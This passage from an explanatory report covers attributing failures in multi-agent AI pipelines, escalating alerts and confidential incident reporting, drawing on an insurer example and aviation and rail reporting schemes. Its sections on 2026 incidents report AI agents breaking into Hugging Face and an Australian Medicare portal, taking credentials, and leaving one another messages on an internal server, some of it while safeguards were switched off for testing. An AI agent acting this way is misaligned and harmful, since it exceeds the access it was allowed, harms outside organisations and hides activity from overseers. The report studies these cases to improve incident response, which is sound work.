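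*ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a control. The program replays the run up to the chosen step and confirms that every tool result is identical to the original. It then continues the run both with the correction and with the agent's original action, which serves as a placebo. The score compares the two success rates:

score = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action.

If correcting the date rescues claim 6208 in 18 of 20 reruns and the placebo rescues it in 6 of 20, the score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A change that rescues it in 7 of 20 scores only 0.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

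Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on its history should test the claim by replaying the run with that history changed, or use an estimator that has been validated by such a test. They also want evidence that the replay restored the original state, and they found no existing method that reports a measured certificate of this. By their standard, a high score on Who&When shows that a method agrees with experts who read the logs, not that it found the causes of failures.

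Rerunning is harder at the insurer than in a benchmark. The policy database may have changed since the night of the failure, and a rerun connected to the real ledger could pay the customer twice. The insurer needs test copies of both, restored to their state that night. Even in TraceElephant, where a test copy was available, rerunning the candidates raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

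A more practical test of attribution is whether it helps anyone repair the system. Feedback from the AgenTracer model improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the steps their method finds makes failed runs succeed.

### Joint causes

Sometimes correcting a single step doesn't prevent the failure. Suppose extraction misreads the date on another storm claim, and policy lookup also fetches last year's terms, which exclude storm damage. If only the date is corrected, the insurer still refuses the claim because of the exclusion, and if only the terms are corrected, it refuses because the loss seems to predate the cover. Neither mistake is decisive under the original definition, even though the run failed.

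*DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to such cases by choosing the error whose correction reduces the failure most. That works if failure comes in degrees, such as the number of wrong fields in a report. If the customer is either paid or not, correcting either mistake alone does not reduce the failure, so the two mistakes are tied.

Another approach is to divide the responsibility. A *Shapley value* is a contributor's average effect over every order in which the contributors could be added. There are two possible orders here, and in each of them the second repair is the one that rescues the claim:

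- Date first, terms second: the terms get the credit.
- Terms first, date second: the date gets the credit.

Each error therefore gets a share of one half. At least one attribution method uses Shapley values to compare agents. For the insurer, equal shares would be a sign that fixing only one stage will not help.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

Engineers also need to know what kind of mistake they are dealing with. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) for this. It sorts failures into 14 modes in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises:

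| Category | Some of its modes | A reading of claim 6208 |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps | The specification did not say how to read ambiguous dates |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information | Extraction guessed the date format instead of asking |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, verifying incorrectly | Draft decision did not compare the date with the cover |

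The Berkeley team first studied seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. A language model labelled the 1,642 traces in the later collection, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This statistic measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If annotators would agree by chance 20% of the time, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agree in

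0.20 + 0.88 × 0.80 ≈ 90%

of cases. The team revised the categories repeatedly while measuring agreement, so newcomers might agree less. The figure also concerns the kind of failure. In TraceElephant, agreement on the responsible agent was 0.72 and on the decisive step 0.64, on a similar scale called Krippendorff's alpha.

A MAST label doesn't establish what caused a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found incorrect verification in successful runs too, though less often than in failed ones. Claim 6208 fits all three categories, so a tally with one label per run would omit two of its weaknesses.

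### Flaws that belong to no single step

Suppose every stage handled claim 6208 as specified. The scan stage passed on the text of the date field, and the extraction stage read the date with the month first. The fault was in the data schema between the stages, which had no field for the invoice's country. The country would have shown how to read the date.

An attribution method has to return a step, and it would probably return extraction. If an engineer then changes extraction to read the day first, that fixes claim 6208 but breaks every American invoice. Adding the country to the handoff fixes both. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that interactions between components can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

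Omissions are even harder to attribute. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that cannot see one another's data. One of its failure modes, which MAST lacks, is that an agent never discovers what another agent could do. If the insurer had a separate agent for foreign invoices and the extraction step never contacted it, the trace would contain no faulty request to correct.

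Attribution is more reliable across many failures than for a single one. On the Magentic-One runs, all three original Who&When methods correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors, even though they usually got the step wrong. The insurer could group a month's failed claims by the suspected stage and the input it received. If extraction is the suspected stage in 80 claims, and 60 of those came from foreign invoices without a country field, the engineer should start with the handoff to extraction.

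## Escalation from an alert to the people affected

An alert should reach someone with the authority to act while that person can still prevent the harm. An engineer who groups a month of failed claims may find the faulty handoff, but by then the customers have their letters. Suppose the insurer's letters and bank transfers go out at 6 a.m., and at 3 a.m. a check for implausible amounts flags claim 4417, the burst pipe valued at €1.84. Someone has three hours to take the alert, judge how serious it is and hold the letters. After 6 a.m., the insurer has to find the customers it has wronged and write to them.

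### Getting the alert to a person

An alert must not depend on the system that has failed. Suppose the insurer's model provider is down one night in 100, and the insurer uses that provider both to process claims and to write its alerts. Every outage also blocks the alert about it. If the insurer instead sends alerts through an unconnected telephone service that is also down one night in 100, both will be down on about one night in 10,000.

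In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI lists a similar lesson from a break-in by its own agents: the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. An agent under suspicion must not have write access to the alerts or the logs.

A delivered alert may also go unread. The insurer's alert should go to one named person, who has to acknowledge it. If that person doesn't do so within ten minutes, the alert goes to the next person on the list, and then to a manager. An unanswered email to a shared inbox isn't escalated unless the sender follows up.

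### More alerts than people can read

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of people who get many false or trivial alarms to respond more slowly, or to stop reading them. The Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Privacy of Client Information in Services Australia* (2025) shows how few reports may turn out to be serious. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Between July 2022 and June 2025 it handled 20,648 reports of possible privacy incidents:

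| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not substantiated | 14,606 | 70.7% |
| Substantiated | 6,042 | 29.3% |
| Of these, serious enough that the law required a notice | 144 | 0.7% of all reports |

Staff had to assess about 143 reports for each one that required a notice, which is about 12 hours of reading at five minutes a report. In internal briefings, the agency linked longer processing times to the rise in reports. The audit measured workload but not attention, so the delays may come from a longer queue rather than from tired staff.

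The insurer can reduce the load by sending one alert for each suspected cause. If 60 claims with continental invoices fail the same check, the on-call engineer needs only one call listing all 60. Alerts that can wait should go into a queue for the morning, and the insurer needs a severity rule to identify them.

### Severity by consequence and reversibility

Many teams would start with a count, such as "call someone if more than 100 claims fail". But 3,000 letters with an outdated logo matter less than one medical report sent to the wrong household. A better rule asks what the error does to the person it hits hardest, and whether the insurer can still undo it completely:

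| | The insurer can fully undo it | The insurer cannot fully undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor consequence** | Queue it: a misspelt street name in an unsent letter | Deal with it the same day: the same letter, already sent |
| **Serious consequence** | Hold the claim now: a wrong refusal in the ledger at 3 a.m. | Call a manager and stop the run: a medical report sent to a stranger |

An error can move between the columns. At 3 a.m. the refusal of claim 4417 is only a ledger entry that a clerk can reverse. After 6 a.m. the letter is on its way, and the customer may borrow money to pay the plumber or give up on the claim. The alert should therefore include the time after which the insurer can no longer undo the error.

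Often nobody knows the consequence yet. In that case the on-call engineer should use the worst cell that the evidence hasn't ruled out, and lower the rating later. The count still matters for deciding how many clerks to call in.

The advantage of a count is that a program can apply it without judgement. The insurer can get most of that advantage by rating each kind of action in advance. A wrong entry in an internal report starts in the top row, and a wrong payment, refusal or disclosure starts in the bottom row.

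### A stop rule for the night run

The scan, extraction, lookup and draft decision stages write only to the insurer's own stores, so they can keep running during an alert. The insurer needs to stop posting, or at least the letters and transfers that follow it. Its rule could have three levels:

1. **One claim.** If a claim fails a check, posting holds that claim.
2. **A group.** If clerks confirm two wrong claims with a common feature, such as a continental invoice, posting holds every claim with that feature.
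3. **The whole run.** If by 5 a.m. nobody can establish which claims the fault has reached, no letters or transfers leave. The same applies if the claim counts don't reconcile, or if the detector misses all the planted errors.

The mailing program should wait for a release signal every morning, so that no letters are mailed if the program that sends the signal crashes. If the mailing program instead sent letters unless it received a stop signal, the same crash would allow them to be mailed.

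Stopping is usually cheaper than it feels at 5 a.m. Suppose a day's delay costs €2 a claim in telephone calls and late payments, or €20,000 for the run. Suppose also that repairing a fully spoiled run costs €40 a claim, or €400,000. (Both prices are invented.) If *p* is the chance that the run is spoiled, stopping is the cheaper choice when

*p* × 400,000 > 20,000, so *p* > 5%.

An engineer who sees a one-in-ten chance that a bad edit has spoiled every claim should stop the run, even though she will be wrong nine times out of ten. The on-call engineer should therefore be able to stop the run alone, while restarting it should require a second person. The calculation leaves out harm that money can't repair, and counting that harm would lower the threshold for stopping further.

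### Finding the customers and telling them

The search for other affected customers has to go back to the date the fault started, not just to the date of the alert. If the instruction to read every point as a decimal mark went live 30 nights ago, and 40 invoices from continental Europe arrive each night, about 1,200 claims need checking. Staff can find them by the instruction version stored in the spans.

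The insurer should first contact the customers who have the least time left to act. Someone whose deadline for disputing a refusal is tomorrow needs a telephone call today. A useful notice covers what went wrong, what the customer should do, what the insurer doesn't know yet and when it will write again. If the insurer waits until it knows everything, customers lose time they could use to protect themselves.

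### The Medicare statistics portal

The escalation chain is longer when an error starts in one organisation and causes harm in another. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the full safeguards of its public products.

The government later commissioned a rapid review. It released the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The most detailed public timeline therefore comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The final row comes from the government's own announcement:

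| Date and time | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
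| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the widely quoted delay of 84 days, counted from 18 June to 10 September. Measured in a single time zone, the delay was just under 83 days. Time zones probably explain the difference, because it was still 18 June in California when the agent entered the portal and still 9 September there when OpenAI sent the email. TechRadar also dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, a day before the date in the Australian timeline.

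About two thirds of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the access. The portal's owner had not detected it either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the access only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review old runs. The evidence had been in its records all along, but the review covered billions of runs.

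OpenAI took the other 29 days to notify the agency. It then emailed an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public, offering a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff checked that inbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, and the email waited more than 35 hours. If OpenAI had also phoned the agency's security team, it could have avoided most of that wait.

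### A low rating based on the first notice

The agency's staff found the email on a Friday, began validating it on the Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on the Tuesday. They then escalated the incident with an impact rating of "low". On 18 September a briefing for the responsible minister repeated that rating and stated that there was no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Those assurances closely matched the ones in OpenAI's email, and the agency's staff were still checking their own logs to see whether the agent had done anything else.

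One of the assurances turned out to be wrong. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces a later statement in which OpenAI lists credentials among the things its model retrieved. OpenAI still found no access to individual patient records. "Low" may fairly describe the harm to patients, but somebody who holds credentials may be able to return, so the rating should have stayed high until the agency had checked its logs or replaced the credentials. Under the severity rule above, the agency would have taken the portal offline on the Friday and lowered the rating afterwards. Researchers would have lost access to some statistics for a few days.

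The account of the agents' contact with three other agencies also changed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling this contact "entirely normal" and limited to public information. OpenAI later wrote that a crime statistics system in New South Wales had also returned configuration data and operational logs. It added that it was unclear whether its agents should have been able to reach some of the information they took from a Victorian health system.

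The news took nine days to get from the government inbox to the prime minister's office. On the ninth day, a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of information security replied that no one had, because the initial effort had gone into verifying and containing the incident. He had also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. By then the portal had been offline for three days, which weakened the case for limiting publicity to protect it while it was vulnerable.

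OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and the response. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises immediate notices with regular updates, and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The credentials show why the updates matter, since a fast first notice is more likely to contain mistakes. The Standard reports that Australia plans to make such notices mandatory.

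### Hugging Face knew first

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. The first visible sign at OpenAI had been an ordinary breakdown. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

Since May, agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. On 4 July their activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and repaired the flaw the agents had used. These steps show that OpenAI understood it had a security problem. But a week later agents were active on the same kind of server again, and this time they got out.

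The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that they were probably its own. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to Willison, OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's internal investigation had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

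OpenAI therefore identified its agents 16 days after the outage and four days after the victim went public. A severity rule based on errors would have closed the outage once the server was running again, whereas one based on consequences would have kept it open until somebody established what else the agents could reach. The stop rule would have paused similar runs in the meantime. A pause might have prevented the attack, but only if the investigators had found the second flaw, which was previously unknown.

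Deleting the messages kept other agents from reading them, but it also removed evidence of what the agents were doing. Responders should copy such messages to a store that the agents can't reach before deleting anything.

OpenAI writes in its report that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had switched some safeguards off during the tests to measure the models' full capabilities. That is reasonable, but alerts can stay on while the controls that block the model are off. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes more monitoring and alerts, and a central process for responding to incidents.

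### The 2026 cases side by side

Other laboratories have disclosed less. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic revealed on 30 July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests going back to April. The AFP article in the Straits Times that describes the inbox mentions in one sentence, without a date, that Google's Gemini had entered several systems.

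| Case | Event | Who noticed first | Operator knew | Affected party told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | 11 or 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI, three other Australian agencies | June | OpenAI, in the same review | Mid-August | Unknown | 24 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Already knew of the attack | 16 July; OpenAI's role by 22 July |
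| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic, according to AFP | Unknown, but by 30 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google, several systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 6 October |

Escalation failed at different points in the two cases with nearly complete dates. In the Hugging Face case, the victim was alert, but the operator did not recognise its own agents. In the Medicare portal case, neither side noticed for almost eight weeks, and then the operator waited another four. The unknown cells make it impossible to rank the companies. OpenAI's delays are easy to measure partly because a parliament forced the release of the emails about them.

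An organisation that never detects an intrusion and is never notified of it would not appear in the table, so the true delays could be longer than these.

### Late notices outside the AI industry

Services Australia, which OpenAI notified too late, has itself been slow to report data breaches. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, it reported 165 serious breaches to the national privacy regulator. According to the Australian National Audit Office, it reported 117 of these (71%) 50 or more days after learning of them. By comparison, OpenAI took 29 days in the Medicare case from documenting the access to sending the email.

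The comparison favours OpenAI, which had to inform only one organisation and did not have to trace individuals. The agency first had to assess whether each breach was likely to cause somebody serious harm. The law allows 30 days for this assessment, and the agency missed that limit in 123 of 170 confirmed breaches between July 2019 and June 2025. The auditors found that it met the requirement in the final year of that period.

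Even after finishing an assessment, the agency was often late by its own standards. It aims to inform the regulator within three business days and the people affected within ten:

| Year | Serious breaches | Late to the regulator | Late to the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 2023–24 | 89 | 82 | 43 |
| 2024–25 | 49 | 42 | 36 |

Many of these delays were short. In 2024–25, the regulator heard about 37 of the 49 breaches three to ten business days after the assessment. But a 2023 internal audit found delays in telling affected people about every notifiable breach it examined, with no clear reason recorded in the files.

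The agency told the auditors that notices take time because staff have to extract the right addresses and arrange support for vulnerable customers. In June 2025 it set up a dedicated mailing service for breach notices. In the following quarter, it informed the affected people late in only one of 13 cases. One good quarter with few breaches doesn't prove that the mailing service caused the improvement, but the insurer can copy the idea with little effort by writing the address query and the draft letter in advance and testing both on an invented fault.

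## Confidential reporting by staff

A member of staff may know about an error before any alert goes off. Suppose the engineer who wrote the insurer's instruction about decimal points rereads it after 30 nights and realises that it makes the pipeline misread continental invoices. She can correct the line in a minute, and the pipeline will read the next invoice properly. But unless she tells somebody, nobody will check the 1,200 or so continental claims already processed for wrong decisions.

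### Why people stay quiet

The engineer has several reasons to say nothing. Confidentiality, limited immunity and a neutral receiver each answer one of them:

| Reason for silence | What the engineer may think | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | "I wrote that line, so they will punish me." | Limited immunity for honest mistakes |
| Loyalty | "My colleague approved the edit." | Confidentiality that covers everyone in the report |
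| Doubt that it matters | "Management will bury it." | A neutral receiver with no reason to hide the problem |
| Contract | "I signed a confidentiality clause." | None of the three; a law has to override the clause |

People in aviation were also reluctant to share information about incidents. In 1966 Bobbie Allen, who headed the US government's air safety bureau, told a seminar in Madrid that they withheld it because they feared lawsuits, regulation and punishment. He promoted a programme for pooling this information, but most airlines surveyed in 1969 declined to join.

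### Two flights into Dulles

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board.

Investigators found that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake as the TWA crew, at the same place, and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the United pilots reported the confusing approach chart to their company's new internal programme. United warned its other pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, also learned of the incident. The warning didn't reach the TWA crew because, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains, no system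 existed for passing such details on to pilots at other airlines.

The FAA announced a national reporting programme in May 1975. According to NASA's paper *ASRS* (c. 2002), the FAA soon recognised that pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA wanted them for its research on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with the FAA paying most of the cost.

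### From the form to the public database

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's newsletter, reprints a report from a private pilot in California. The pilot called air traffic control at least four times, got no answer and flew lower to stay beneath controlled airspace. While following the coast, the pilot strayed half a mile into the restricted core around Monterey for about a minute. The pilot attributed the error to a loss of awareness and to poor radio reception, which the pilot said had persisted for years and could be fixed by a relay station on a ridge.

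NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to such a report:

1. **File.** Anyone may report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details.
2. **Screen.** Two analysts read the report within five working days. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators, with the names still attached.
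3. **Warn.** If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert before the full analysis.
4. **Group and select.** Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to examine in detail.
5. **Call back.** An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a point.
6. **Remove the identity.** NASA returns the strip with a date stamp and keeps no copy. It also deletes details that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the report.
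7. **Publish and destroy.** The coded record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The main advantage of confidential reporting over an anonymous form is that the analyst can call the pilot and ask why they descended instead of climbing. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, it can no longer name the reporter, even under pressure. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA bars them from continuing to work for the FAA or an airline. The FAA writes that NASA has never breached confidentiality, but the FAA sponsors the system, so it is not an independent source.

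### What the regulator gives up

The FAA makes two separate promises. It will not use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, to punish anybody, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. It can still learn of a violation in another way, for example from radar. In that case it may record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

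| Condition | The Monterey pilot |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | Probably met, since the pilot turned back on noticing |
| It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence | Apparently met |
| The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years | Unknown |
| The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware or should have become aware of it | The returned strip would prove it |

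A pilot can file any number of reports but can usually benefit from the waiver only once in five years, because using it involves a finding of violation, which counts against the next request. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

If the insurer copied these rules, the engineer who misjudged the decimal point would qualify, but a manager who knowingly switched off a check to meet a deadline would not. The accident exception also limits the system mainly to near misses and lesser problems, such as a refusal that a clerk stopped before the letter went out. An intrusion into a government's computers would be a matter for investigators.

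### Twelve thousand reports a month

In its early days ASRS received about 400 reports a month. In June 2026 it received 11,992:

| Reporters | Reports in June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 5,792 | 48% |
| Flight attendants | 2,022 | 17% |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,896 | 16% |
| Military and others | 1,218 | 10% |
| Controllers | 432 | 4% |
| Dispatchers | 343 | 3% |
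| Mechanics | 289 | 2% |

Most reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now arrive through airlines. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the government's budget office, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100, or 85%. The processing contract costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report at that volume.

Few reports lead to an alert. NASA issued 35 alerts in June 2026, one for every 343 reports it received that month. *Alert bulletins* cover urgent hazards, and *For Your Information* notices cover the rest. NASA discusses selected alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference, but it cannot order anyone to act.

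A 2023 alert concerned a painted "X" on the pavement at Los Angeles airport that pilots could miss in bad weather. The airport replied that the marking met the standard, but said it would repaint it larger and closer to the runway edge. In response to another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern and promised a correction.

### ASAP and CIRAS

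Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began at American Airlines in 1994, employees report to their own airline, and a committee from the company, the union and the regulator (the FAA) reviews the reports. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA protects the reporter's licence. The committee normally accepts a report unless it was false or the conduct was intentional, criminal or involved drugs or alcohol. By March 2025, there were 767 such programmes at 262 operators.

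An airline programme can respond with training or a change to the company's own procedures. NASA's 2002 paper lists the weaknesses of such a programme: fear of liability can distort an investigation, reporters may hold back, and a company may suppress an embarrassing finding. Other airlines learn nothing if the company doesn't share what it finds, as happened after the United near miss. NASA runs the rival model, so it has an interest in this comparison. The number of reports that airlines forward, many of them from ASAP, suggests that a regulator's presence doesn't stop people from reporting when the regulator has agreed in advance not to punish them, but it doesn't show whether they leave out the worst details.

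A team from Strathclyde University, working with ScotRail, started Britain's Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service (CIRAS) in 1996. After a 1999 crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, the government required all mainline rail companies to join. CIRAS belongs to the industry's safety board but operates independently, and its members fund it. It has 1,900 member companies, according to CIRAS's *what is confidentiality and why is it important*.

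A CIRAS analyst interviews the reporter by telephone, sends the concern to the company without identifying details, and passes the company's answer back to the reporter. That answer responds more directly than a newsletter can to doubts about whether reporting matters. CIRAS receives more complaints about working conditions than reports from people about their own mistakes. CIRAS's *periodic insights 25 26* describes one concern about a platform where staff dispatched the same type of train in several ways.

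| | ASRS | ASAP | CIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA | The reporter's airline, with the union and the FAA | CIRAS analysts |
| Protection | Confidentiality, and a waiver of FAA penalties | Protection from FAA action against the licence | Confidentiality |
| Who acts on it | Whoever receives the alert | The airline and the FAA | The company concerned |
| Who can learn from it | Anyone, through the database | Mainly the airline, unless it shares | The company, and readers of the newsletter |

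### Why the counts don't measure safety

A voluntary system receives only the events that somebody chose to report. Suppose the insurer's staff know of 100 errors in one year and report 20% of them. The next year they know of 60 and, because they trust the system more, report 60%:

100 × 0.20 = 20 reports, then 60 × 0.60 = 36 reports.

Reports have risen by 80% even though errors have fallen by 40%. A manager who treats the rise in reports as bad news may discourage staff from reporting errors.

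NASA warns that near collisions reported to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can seem concentrated in one area only because pilots there know the system better. It treats the number of reports as a lower limit on the number of events. From 1988 to 1994, for example, ASRS received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude, so the true number was probably higher. The count is a lower limit only if the reports are accurate and analysts have matched duplicates, and NASA does not verify the reports.

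A fall in reports is equally hard to interpret. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. In a group of ASAP programmes run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), monthly reports fell from 210 to 146 between January and June 2025. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests seasonal variation, better safety and lower participation as possible reasons. The insurer still needs its random sample of claims to measure how often errors occur.

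### Did it make flying safer?

The best evidence is a report that led to an alert and then a repair, as with the marking in Los Angeles. Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, counted 1,464 reports and 130 alerts in the system's first quarter. Recipients answered 108 of the alerts and were acting on 70. An older edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that recipients answered only 24% to 36% of alerts and notices each year between 1999 and 2006. Some of the others may have fixed the problem without replying, but NASA had no confirmation.

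NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, such as the 1981 rule that bars crews from non-essential tasks during critical parts of a flight. Its 1996 newsletter claimed that the system had saved lives "without any doubt". The 2026 anniversary issue is worded more carefully and calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

The second position is easier to defend because all US airlines gained access to ASRS at once, which left no comparable group without it. Other safety measures also arrived in the same years, including devices that warn crews when they are flying too close to the ground. The record supports the claim that confidential reports lead to specific repairs, but not any estimate of how many crashes they prevented.

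### Channels for AI staff

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for an anonymous way to report concerns to company boards, regulators and an independent organisation.

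*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in 2025 by a group of academics convened by the state's governor, discusses whistleblower protection alongside incident reports from companies and users. It points out that a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law. An employee who reports this would have no protection under a rule that covers only illegal acts.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly protects staff who report problems. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and may not use contracts to prevent such warnings. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report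 contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their report must concern a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by harm such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The insurer's engineer meets neither condition. A tester at an AI laboratory who sees agents leaving one another messages on a server, and doesn't yet know what they will do next, might also meet neither.

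The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report such breaches from August 2026. Because the office both receives reports and enforces the rules, an arrangement the FAA rejected in 1975, the channel is better suited to accusing an employer than to admitting one's own mistake.

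Laboratories also have internal reporting channels. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which includes a hotline, in 2024, and Anthropic's safety policy of that year committed the company to a process for reporting breaches anonymously. These channels can get a problem fixed quickly, but, as with United's programme, the lessons stay inside the company. No existing channel collects near misses from staff across the industry and sends the lessons to every laboratory.

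### How far the analogy holds

**Few employers.** ASRS can hide a pilot among many thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* warns that the content of a disclosure can reveal who made it. Suppose 200 people test models at one laboratory. A report mentions a model that a quarter of them worked on, a week when a fifth were on duty and a tool that a tenth use. If these details are independent, they leave

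200 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1 person.

Omitting details such as the tool involved makes it harder to work out who submitted a report. CIRAS already does something similar. According to its *Protecting your identity*, its reports never include job titles and name a location only if enough people work there. An organisation receiving AI incident reports could also wait until several laboratories had reported similar problems, then combine the reports. Some warnings would then arrive late or not at all. According to CIRAS's *who does our confidentiality protect*, it cannot take certain concerns forward because of confidentiality.

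The evidence for an AI failure is often in traces that belong to the employer and contain customers' data, whereas an airport can inspect its own pavement after an alert. An employee who copies these traces may break a contract or the law. The reporter can instead give the date and trace identifier, so that an authority with the power to demand the log knows which one to request. The authority would have to request it before the company's deletion date.

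Many warnings can be given without the log. After the outage at OpenAI on 4 July 2026, an alert to other laboratories could have read: "Agents have used a package server to leave one another messages. Check yours." Each laboratory could then have searched its own traces. The alert would not have had to name OpenAI, though a detailed description of the flaw might have helped attackers.

The FAA can offer immunity to pilots who report incidents because it can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no licence, and are more likely to fear dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of their shares. A regulator cannot waive these punishments because only the employer can impose them.

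An employer can waive its power to discipline staff who report errors. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, under agreements involving the rail companies and their regulator. According to its 2025 filing, people who report to it can be entitled to protection from action by their employer as well as from fines. An AI laboratory or the insurer could sign a similar agreement. The insurer might promise not to dismiss anyone who reports an inadvertent error within ten days of discovering it. The engineer would then risk more by quietly correcting the decimal instruction than by reporting the 1,200 claims.

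## Reports from outsiders and public incident databases

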